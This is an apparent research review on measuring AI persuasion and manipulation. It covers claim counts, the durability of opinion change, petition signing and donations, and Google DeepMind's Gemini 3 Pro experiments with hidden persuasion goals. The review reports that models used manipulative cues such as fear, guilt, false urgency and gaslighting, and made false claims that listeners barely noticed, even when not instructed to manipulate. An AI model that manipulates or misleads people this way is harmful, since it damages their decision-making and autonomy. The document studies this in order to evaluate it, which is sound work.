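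It is also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Which explanation is right matters for judging manipulation, because a listener who is impressed by quantity alone hasn't assessed the reasons.

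In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a researcher describes a smaller experiment in which GPT-4 also wrote much more than human persuaders did, eight sentences to their two. It made more arguments and gave more practical help, such as naming vegan brands. But it was more agreeable too, and people found it more pleasant to talk to, so the number of arguments wasn't the only difference.

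Chen, Kalla and Le's results are harder to reconcile with claim density as the explanation. They had a model rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten strategies. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers changed opinions no more than others. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, was associated with the largest changes, and challenging the listener was associated with smaller ones.

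The findings may conflict partly because of how they were measured. The rating recorded how prominent the evidence was, not the number of claims, and a chatbot can make thirty checkable claims without naming a source. Cause and effect may also run the other way within a conversation. A model may cite more evidence and argue harder because its partner is resisting, and suggest a petition because its partner has already changed their mind. Neither study randomly assigned the number of claims while holding everything else constant, so claim density is a good explanation of AI's lead but hasn't been shown to be the cause.

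### False claims that listeners did not notice

The number of claims seems to matter a great deal, and listeners in the 2026 experiments barely discounted the false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate and accurate claims were equally associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. Counting only accurate claims predicted a group's persuasive effect less well than counting all claims.

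Software did the fact-checking, and its mistakes would weaken any correlation, so listeners may have been slightly better at noticing falsehoods than the 0.05 correlation suggests. They also had little time to check anything, since an AI that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes leaves less than half a minute for each.

These findings show that accuracy mattered little, but believability may still have mattered, because the false claims might well have had no effect if people had recognised them as false. Listeners' judgements of individual claims are different from their judgements of their partner, and only the partner's human-likeness moved in the opposite direction to persuasion. An evaluator studying believability in conversation would learn more by asking people whether they accept particular claims than by asking whether they were talking to a person.

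### Arguing back

People may also behave differently when they think their partner is a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants they were talking with an AI and others they were talking with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

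People who believed they were talking with an AI argued less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to change an AI's mind. Since they defended their own position less, they became more open to the opposing one.

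Passing as human would have been a disadvantage for a chatbot like this. The explanation also shows why a result about posts may not apply to conversations. Arguing with a post can't change what it says, whoever wrote it, so an AI label gives readers no new reason to stop arguing. That fits the finding by Gallegos and colleagues that such labels made almost no difference.

Other evidence is mixed. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Zakary Tormala and a colleague, Lu, found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI wrote them, because they consider AI better informed and less intent on persuading them. The magazine Reason describes debates in which people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further toward its position. But these participants had to guess whether their opponent was an AI,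 and those who found an opponent convincing may have been more likely to guess that it was.

However, in the 2025 experiment on college tuition by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, it made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI. Perhaps people defend their political opinions against humans and AIs alike, but don't bother to defend their exercise routines against an AI. The advantage can also disappear if people distrust the particular model. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants who had reason to see ChatGPT as politically biased were less persuaded by three-round conversations with it about economic misconceptions. A general label such as "AI" may therefore matter less than what people believe about the particular system.

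### The people who agreed to talk

These experiments show that current models can change the stated opinions of people who agree to talk with them, often by more than skilled human persuaders can. Inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because in the 2026 experiments part of it was still measurable five to ten months after the conversations. AI was also better than canvassers at raising small donations, so its advantage over them extended beyond survey answers.

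However, the effect sizes in the 2026 experiments come from people who had signed up for paid research and passed a check that they were engaging with the task. Many took part in several conversations. AI had a significant lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but all of those subgroups consisted of these volunteers. People who would never start such a conversation, or would leave after one message, may respond differently.

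Some volunteers also respond more than others. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed partly anchored to their first opinions even after repeated conversations with AI. Those who changed more tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. If such people are also more likely to use chatbots, the effect on actual users could be larger than the survey average. If a campaign's chatbot attracts mainly people who already agree with it, their views will have less room to change. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position, but only 3.7 among those who started out fairly favourable to it.

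The human opponents were also limited, because they had to type and were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. A canvasser on a doorstep can speak much faster than they can type, and can use their voice and expression. A friend or a family doctor can also draw on an existing relationship. The experiments therefore support the claim that AI beats skilled strangers in typed conversation, and an evaluator who cites them should include both qualifications.

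## Testing whether the change lasts and whether people act on it

In most persuasion experiments, people give their opinion within minutes of finishing the message or conversation, when they remember its arguments best. Someone who has just read five reasons to raise the minimum wage may remember only one a week later, and by then may also have seen an opposing advertisement or talked to a friend who runs a café. Their first answer was probably sincere, but it's weak evidence of what they will think next month.

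How long a change has to last depends on what the persuader wants. A charity needs the effect to last only until the donor pays, and a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs it to last until the next day. A government trying to turn a foreign public against an alliance may need it to last for years.

### How follow-up surveys work

In a follow-up survey, researchers ask the same participants the original questions weeks or months later, without repeating the message. They have to survey the control group again too, because opinions drift with the news and because people recruited for holding an extreme view tend to give a milder answer the next time, whatever happens in between (regression to the mean). Durability is the later effect divided by the immediate one, with both measured among the same people and against the control group.

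Some people never answer the second invitation. Dollman (2025) warns in *Debunkbot Analysis* that missing answers can undo random assignment, as dropouts can during the experiment. Suppose a message has no lasting effect, and 100 of the 200 people in each group support a policy. In the control group, 80 supporters and 80 opponents return, so support is 50%. In the message group, 80 supporters return but only 60 opponents, because the message annoyed the policy's opponents. Support there is 80 ÷ 140, or about 57%, so the researchers find a lasting effect of 7 percentage points that doesn't exist.

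Researchers can compare return rates between groups, but equal rates don't rule out bias from dropout, since the groups may lose different kinds of people. They can also give extra weight to returning participants who resemble those who dropped out, or calculate how much the result would change if the missing people had answered in the least favourable way. These checks are easier if most people come back.

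### Ten months after a conversation with AI

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone who had taken part in their experiments comparing AI with expert human persuaders. In the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69% of the original participants, answered again. Their conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

| | Effect minutes after (points) | Effect at follow-up (points) | Share retained |
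|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| AI's lead | 5.6 | 1.5 | 27% |

After ten months, 15% of the AI's effect remained (1.9 ÷ 12.9). The published figure is 14%, presumably calculated before rounding. Most of the change had gone, though it is perhaps surprising that one conversation of about 15 minutes still had any effect.

The percentages in the last column are less certain than they look. The 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and the one for human persuaders from −1.1 to 1.9. Human persuaders may have retained none of their effect, or as much as a quarter of it. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that AI still had the larger effect (by 0.5 to 2.4 points) than that its effects fade more slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign that AI's effects faded faster, though they had some reason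 to expect it. AI's long, fast messages may have left listeners less time to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

Detecting a small remaining effect also takes a large sample. Halving an effect quadruples the sample needed, so detecting 1.9 points takes about (12.9 ÷ 1.9)² ≈ 46 times as many people as detecting 12.9. A follow-up with a few hundred people could easily miss the smaller effect.

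Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up. Return rates were similar for people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human, and AI's lead held after reweighting and under the least favourable assumptions about people who did not return. These checks concern AI's lead, but the 1.9-point figure also depends on who returned from the control group.

The survey also can't show when the effect faded, because it provides only one measurement after the first day. Opinions might have mostly reverted within a fortnight or drifted back slowly over the year. A campaign deciding when to use a chatbot would want to know which, and an evaluator could find out by following up different random groups after a week, a month and three months. No one has shown whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or increase it.

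### Conspiracy beliefs two months later

Changes to conspiracy beliefs seem to have lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo talk with people who believed a conspiracy theory and present evidence against their version of it. The control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who had been 80% confident would typically end up at about 64%. The effect was still present two months later.

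These figures come from a correction. In June 2026 the journal Science published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice warning readers about the article while the editors investigate. Phelan wrote that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. The data they released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers who answered both before and after the conversation. Only the first of the two experiments included follow-ups, at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the change lasts comes from the smaller part of the sample, 748 people after screening.

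Other experiments strongly support the immediate effect. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was a human.

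There is less evidence on whether the change lasts. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 Americans, 896 of whom returned after about five weeks. The conversation had lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated chat.

Rabb and colleagues' results also show how much the "share retained" depends on how it is calculated. Among people who talked with the debunking model, average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. Belief was therefore down 14.9 points at first and 12.0 points later, which suggests that 80% of the effect remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen by the follow-up, probably through regression to the mean, so part of the 12.0-point drop would have happened anyway.

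The researchers' main estimate of how much of the change lasted was 49%. They looked at whether the people whose answers moved most on the day had also moved most by the follow-up. The figure would be 100% if everyone had kept their whole change and 0% if no trace of it remained. Because this method compares people with one another, someone who lowered their rating on the day for their own reasons, and stuck to the lower rating, would raise the figure even if the conversation had done nothing. A simple comparison of the groups at follow-up avoids this problem, and it showed a significant remaining effect on belief.

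A control group matters even more on a public website. Dollman analysed data from DebunkBot, a site where anyone can have such a conversation. Of the visitors who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory and 17% became more certain. But most visitors left before finishing, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. Without a control group, nobody can say how many of those who shared their data would have lowered their rating just from being asked twice, without the conversation.

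The conspiracy follow-ups came after one or two months and the political one typically after ten months, so the results don't establish that AI's effects on conspiracy beliefs last while its effects on political opinions fade. The subject may also matter. A rebuttal can remove the particular fact a theory rested on, and little in the following months may restore it, whereas arguments about taxes or immigration keep returning in the news.

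In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. How long a false belief lasts therefore depends partly on whether anyone corrects it.

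In the same experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts after their conversations. The posts were much more accurate when the AI had argued against a conspiracy theory, but arguing for one had little effect on them, even though it had raised participants' belief in the theory.

### Signing real petitions

Mock posts are only a stand-in for behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed real petitions, using two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked with a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to persuade them to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, the voting system and the treatment of mother pigs, without revealing this aim. The control group discussed something like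 recycling. Everyone could then open the petition's website, where signing meant giving a name and email address and agreeing to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted people as signing only if they completed every step.

Conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in September 2025. In March 2026, when the researchers used newer models and strategies designed to produce action, the increase was 19.7 points. People in the first experiment also gave about 8 pence more to the organisation behind the petition. The effect on effort was weaker. When people could click a button up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation, the conversation added 2.3 clicks, and this increase was no longer significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

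These are large effects for such short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared them with earlier experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassers, and found them similar or larger, although the earlier studies varied widely. But the control group spent those seven minutes on another subject, so part of the effect may come from thinking about the petition at all. A third group that read the petition's own leaflet for seven minutes would show how much the model added.

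The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, telling the model to supply facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount in both cases. In the second experiment, the same strategy was among the best of eight for changing attitudes but the worst for signing, which it raised by 16.2 points. Signing rose most, by 23.7 points, when the model was free to combine all the strategies. Helping people make a concrete plan to sign came next, at 21.2 points.

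### What 15 and 8 conditions can show

Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this gap by correlating each experimental condition's effect on support with its effect on signing. A condition might be one model with one type of instruction. The correlation would be close to 1 if the conditions that changed support most also raised signing most. It was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the 8 strategies of the second.

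Thousands of people took part, but the correlations are calculated across conditions, so the sample sizes are 15 and 8. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for each correlation. It converts the correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions, and converts the two results back to correlations.

| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
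|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |

The first experiment makes a very strong relationship unlikely, but a correlation of 0.5 would fit both. The second says little on its own.

Chance error also pulls the observed correlations toward zero. Each strategy in the second experiment had about 1,000 participants. If around 40% of them signed, chance would typically move a strategy's signing rate by 1.5 percentage points, and the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. In the first experiment, with about 430 people per condition, chance would typically move the rate by more than 2 points. When conditions hardly differ in signing rate, no measure can predict the differences well.

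The result for factual information is the stronger evidence because it compares much larger groups and appeared in both experiments. Conditions in which people said they had learned more tended to have larger effects on attitudes (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). Both sets of correlations use the same few conditions, so the attitude correlations show that the experiments could detect a strong relationship where one existed.

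A person's opinion may still have a bearing on whether they sign. The correlations compare conditions rather than individuals, so people who already supported a petition may have been far more likely to sign it than people who opposed it.

### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mainly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with a distinction from political science between conversion, which changes an opponent's mind, and mobilisation, which gets a supporter to act.

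Suppose a model talks with 100 supporters of a petition and 100 opponents. It raises the number of supporters who sign from 30 to 60 without changing any of their opinions. Ten opponents become mildly favourable, but none of them signs. A survey of attitudes would show only the small shift among opponents and miss the 30 extra signatures.

A check by the researchers suggests that the pattern did not arise simply because strong supporters had no room to move up a seven-point scale. The analysis was exploratory, so another experiment should test the pattern. If it holds, an evaluation that measures only attitudes will understate how much a model can help a movement whose supporters mostly don't act.

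### Donations and small stakes

Fundraising also depends largely on getting sympathetic people to act. In their last experiment against expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants talked with either the model or a canvasser, typically for ten minutes, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The researchers instructed the model to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

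Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised donations by 21.3 points and the canvassers raised them by 6.6. One point is 1% of the bonus, or a penny, so AI raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did, a difference of 14.7 points. More people donated after talking with AI, and those who donated gave more.

Linch makes the serious objection that this overstates AI's advantage, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to real donations. The canvassing firm's earlier work for the charity brought in £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. In the experiment, participants gave away part of a bonus they had just received, which was worth about five minutes of their pay. AI still beat the canvassers at the same small task, but it is unknown whether it could persuade more people to set up a monthly payment. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves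 warn that larger donations and votes may be different.

About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and made the same choice. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donation. AI's estimated lead was 1.4 points, with an interval from 2.2 points behind to 5.0 ahead, so most of the original 14.7-point lead had gone. This matters if the charity wanted regular donors. But a short-lived effect can still have a permanent result if people act while it lasts. The charity had already received the money from the first donation, and signatures on a petition remain there after the signers lose interest.

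### When attitudes are a guide to behaviour

The petition results seem to conflict with a much larger body of research. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 message variations, which are choices about how to present a case. How much better one version did than the other was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This would allow a vaccination campaign to test its leaflets with a questionnaire instead of waiting to see who gets vaccinated.

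Both findings could be right. The simplest explanation is that 15 and 8 conditions are too few to rule out the moderate relationship that O'Keefe's evidence suggests. The strategies in the petition study were also unusual. Several aimed to turn existing support into action, for example by helping people plan when and how to sign, which can work without changing anyone's opinion of the cause. If O'Keefe's studies mostly compared two ways of arguing for the same thing, the better argument would tend to do better on every measure.

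Which attitude a study measures may matter too. The petition study asked people what they thought of the petition and the organisation, not what they thought of signing. Someone can fully support protecting trees and still not sign because they don't want more emails. Answers to questions about signing itself, such as whether someone intends to sign this week, might have matched the signatures more closely.

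O'Keefe's finding also concerns which of two messages works better, not how much behaviour either one produces. In an invented case, one leaflet raises support for a vaccine by 10 points and vaccinations by 3, while another raises support by 8 points and vaccinations by 1. The first leaflet does better by 2 points on both measures, but someone who assumed that all its new supporters would get vaccinated would expect vaccinations to rise by 10 points instead of 3. An evaluator can therefore use attitudes to help choose between two similar arguments. But to estimate how many signatures, payments or votes an operation will gain, the evaluator has to count them both among people who saw the messages and in a control group.

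## Testing for manipulation rather than persuasion

A chatbot can get someone to sign a petition by giving them good reasons or by frightening them with an invented danger. An evaluator who only counts signatures can't tell which happened, so even a large and lasting effect on behaviour doesn't show manipulation. Showing it requires evidence of how the chatbot changed the person's behaviour.

### How the change comes about

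*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out the account behind Google DeepMind's tests. Under its definitions, both rational persuasion and manipulation involve model output that is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rational persuasion relies on facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.

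Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a savings account to a customer. It is using rational persuasion if it truthfully says that the account pays 4% interest, but manipulation if it falsely says that the offer ends tonight, even if the account is the customer's best option.

El-Sayed and colleagues separate the harm done by the process from the harm done by the outcome. In their example of rational persuasion that ends badly, someone accepts good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation, on their account, harms the person's autonomy even when it ends well. The outcome alone therefore doesn't show whether someone was manipulated.

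Playing on someone's guilt can override their judgement without giving them a false belief, so manipulation doesn't require deception. But appealing to emotion isn't manipulative in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that relevant feelings belong in good decisions, so a doctor who alarms a smoker with accurate figures isn't necessarily manipulating the smoker.

They also rank the ways a model can persuade by how likely each is to harm someone's decision-making. Deception and tactics such as threats and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own sense of reality) rank highest, and personalisation ranks lowest. Choosing the argument that matters most to a listener leaves the listener free to judge it, although personalisation can also make a manipulative tactic more effective.

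### Selective arguments, floods of claims and honest mistakes

An advocate who lists five real benefits of a policy and leaves out its cost has said nothing false. El-Sayed and colleagues include cherry-picking among the mechanisms of persuasion, but they don't treat all selection as manipulative, since every speaker has to choose what to mention. Selection becomes manipulative when it exploits a bias to hide the most relevant information or distract from it. The listener's expectations presumably matter too. People expect a car advert to leave out the car's faults, but they don't expect a financial adviser to be so selective.

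An evaluator could test a selective argument by later showing participants what the model left out. If most of them return to their old opinion, the argument's effect depended on the omission. Some participants may keep their new opinion to seem consistent, so the test could miss some cases.

Persuasion that presents claims faster than a listener can check them is harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that an argument in technical terms the listener can't understand is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, and the same reasoning could cover arguments that arrive too fast to assess. But if one of the claims answered the listener's actual doubt, they changed their mind for a reason. An experiment could distinguish the two cases by giving one group thirty strong points and another group thirty trivial ones. If the trivial points worked just as well, people would be responding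 to the number of points.

A model may give a wrong figure because its training data contained the error. The definition of manipulative output could cover this mistake, since it includes "misrepresenting information" and doesn't mention intention. El-Sayed and colleagues note, however, that on a more careful account, someone who states a falsehood is deceiving only if they do so deliberately and with malicious intent, not if they believe it. Akbulut and colleagues also describe manipulation as deliberate.

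It is unclear what "deliberate" means for a language model. If an operator instructed the model to mislead people, the operator supplies the intention. If there was no such instruction, an evaluator can check which side the errors favour. A model that argues for a policy and makes ten mistakes that all help its case is more suspicious than one whose mistakes fall on both sides.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

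Akbulut and colleagues based their experiment on this account. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each person considered one choice about public policy, finance or health.

Participants first gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Manipulation instructions:** The model had a hidden goal, to move the person towards one option, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
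- **Goal only:** The model had the same kind of hidden goal, but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to invent information or deceive the person.
- **Cards:** The person talked to nobody and turned over cards with arguments for one side.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, in one case at some apparent cost to themselves.

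| Subject | Choice | Action without payment | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest a small extra bonus |
| Health | Choose between two food supplements | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

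The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. Until then, participants had reason to think their choices would affect their pay. This made the stakes more realistic than in a questionnaire, but the bonuses were only a few dollars or pounds, so the stakes were still far lower than in a decision about a pension or a medical treatment.

One of the two things the researchers measured was efficacy, which is how much people changed. A person who started on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. A person who already agreed, or was neutral, counted if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 would have to reach 80.

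Propensity is how often the model tried to manipulate. Another language model read its replies and looked for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and attempts to make people doubt either their own perception or the people and institutions around them. The score is a simple share:

propensity = replies with at least one cue ÷ all replies

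### Results by subject and country

The percentages below come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" is the percentage of people starting on the opposite side who switched, and "strengthened view" is the percentage of everyone else whose view became stronger.

| Outcome | Manipulation instructions | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
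| Policy: strengthened view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened view | 59% | 50% | 58% |
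| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In policy, both versions of the model did significantly better than the cards on opinions and petition signing, but not on donations. In finance, both did better on opinions and on investing the bonus. In health, neither version significantly affected what people did, and the goal-only version strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did.

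Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking with the model that had manipulation instructions and 175 did not, so the odds were 327 ÷ 175 = 1.87. For the cards, the odds were 153 ÷ 282 = 0.54. The odds ratio is 1.87 ÷ 0.54, or about 3.4. The share of people who changed sides less than doubled, from 35% with the cards to 65% with the model, so the odds ratio does not mean that 3.4 times as many people changed sides.

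They conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but acknowledge that this ranking depends partly on the cards. The health cards took the form of focus group reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the model was compared against a stronger baseline. With manipulation instructions, the model got a larger share of people to change sides on health (55%) than on policy (49%). Participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

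Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on policy and health, for example by signing or paying, although fewer of them strengthened their views. More than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference.

The country results pool all three conditions, including the cards. People in India signed and paid more often, but they might have done the same after reading cards, so the results don't show that AI had more influence on them. The policies also differed between countries. A test of whether AI affects Indians more than Britons would have to compare the gap between model and cards in each country. The results are still a good reason not to assume that a test on British volunteers applies in India.

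These efficacy figures don't measure manipulation alone. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to the model's honest arguments. The figures also don't measure harm, because the model argued for either option and a person it moved into the steadier fund counts the same as one it moved into the risky fund.

### Whether manipulative cues changed more minds

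In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only a goal. An operator who never asks for manipulation may therefore still get some.

More than tripling the number of cues produced hardly any extra change. On policy, 49% of opponents changed sides with the manipulation instructions and 46% without them. The petition and donation figures were also nearly the same, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

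The number of cues predicts the effect poorly, as a rough calculation shows. With manipulation instructions, the model got about 18 percentage points more opponents to change sides than the cards did. If the cues had caused this whole difference, in proportion to how often they appeared, the goal-only version would have beaten the cards by about 5 points (18 × 8.8 ÷ 30.3), but it beat them by 14.

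With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point gap between the two versions runs from about −3 to +9 points. A large benefit from the extra cues is therefore unlikely on these policies, but a modest one is possible.

Instructions to manipulate made more difference in finance and health than in policy. Across the three subjects, the version with those instructions had a significant advantage over the goal-only version in 3 of 12 comparisons: strengthening views in finance, and both measures of opinion in health. In health, it led 55% of people to change sides, compared with 41% for the goal-only version. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the model judge, so nobody knows whether cues caused that gap. Only the goal-only version was told not to deceive, so the other version may have made bolder claims about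 the supplements.

When Akbulut and colleagues looked at individual policy conversations, they found that people were less likely to change their beliefs or act when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. A model may turn to fear because the person is already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires. Chance may also explain some of the links, because the researchers didn't correct for testing many cues and outcomes at once. A better test would randomly decide whether the model adds a particular appeal to an otherwise identical argument.

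Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no evidence that the newer model influenced people more.

If attempts at manipulation don't always have the intended effect, an evaluator who counts manipulative phrases in a model's output and concludes that it can manipulate the public makes the same mistake as one who relies on credibility ratings. Both infer an effect on people from a feature of the text. A low count doesn't prove the model is safe either. The eight cues don't include plain false statements, so a model that invented statistics in a calm, friendly tone could score close to zero.

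Counting manipulative cues is still useful. If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, a developer should want to know how often its model uses such cues, and can train the model to use them less. The developer would need a controlled experiment to measure the model's influence on people.

An evaluator needs both kinds of evidence from the same test to show that manipulation caused a change. The best test compares a model using manipulative tactics with the same model making the same case honestly. Google DeepMind's two versions come close to this, although the "honest" version still used some cues. Comparing the manipulative version only with cards, or with no message, mixes the effect of the tactics with that of the arguments.

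### The objection that nobody can apply the definition

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames a client about their body. If the client starts exercising, it may be impossible to tell whether the health information or the shaming was responsible. Critics can reasonably object that such an unclear category is a poor basis for a test, let alone a rule.

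The checks on Google DeepMind's model judge support the objection. On clear examples, the judge was right 95% of the time. On a harder set, mostly passages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another no better than with the judge. The researchers measured agreement on a small sample with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.15 between experts and the model judge, and slightly below 0 between experts and ordinary raters.

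One reply is that some cases are clear even if the border between persuasion and manipulation isn't. People who disagree about when a sales pitch becomes too pushy still agree that a fake deadline is dishonest. Another is that judging by outcomes is no easier. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that advice to count calories may help one user and harm another who is already underweight, and a developer can't tell which user will get it. Before release, a developer can observe what its model says much more reliably than it can predict the eventual harm.

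These replies justify measuring propensity, but the measurements are still imprecise. A difference as large as 30% against 9% probably reflects a real difference in behaviour, even with a poor judge, but 11% against 9% between two models could easily come from the judge's errors. Evaluators should publish their definitions with examples, have several people rate each passage, and report how often the raters disagreed.

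Asking participants would not be a reliable way to identify manipulation. In policy discussions, people rated the model instructed to manipulate them 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, compared with 3.7 for the version given only a goal, even though both versions argued for one side throughout.

### Where companies and the EU draw the line

Rules on AI manipulation differ in whether they require evidence of an effect, a manipulative method, or actual harm.

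Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI.

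Showing that a model has reached this level would require evidence of large, repeatable effects on both beliefs and behaviour in a field such as finance, plus an argument that misuse of the model would lead to severe harm. A high count of manipulative cues wouldn't be enough. The framework doesn't say how large a "substantial" change is, and it describes the level as exploratory.

Google DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds and examines a model more closely when it reaches one. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model publicly. It must support that judgement with a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

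For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind relied mainly on efficacy, which it measured in an experiment with 610 people in the UK. The model influenced people more than cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and the results were not close to the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

That conclusion is plausible, since nothing in the results suggests severe harm, but the similarity to the earlier model is weak support for it. An experiment of this size could miss a modest improvement, and the framework's baseline is a world without generative AI, not the previous Gemini. A company that compared each model only with the one before it could miss a large increase made up of several small ones.

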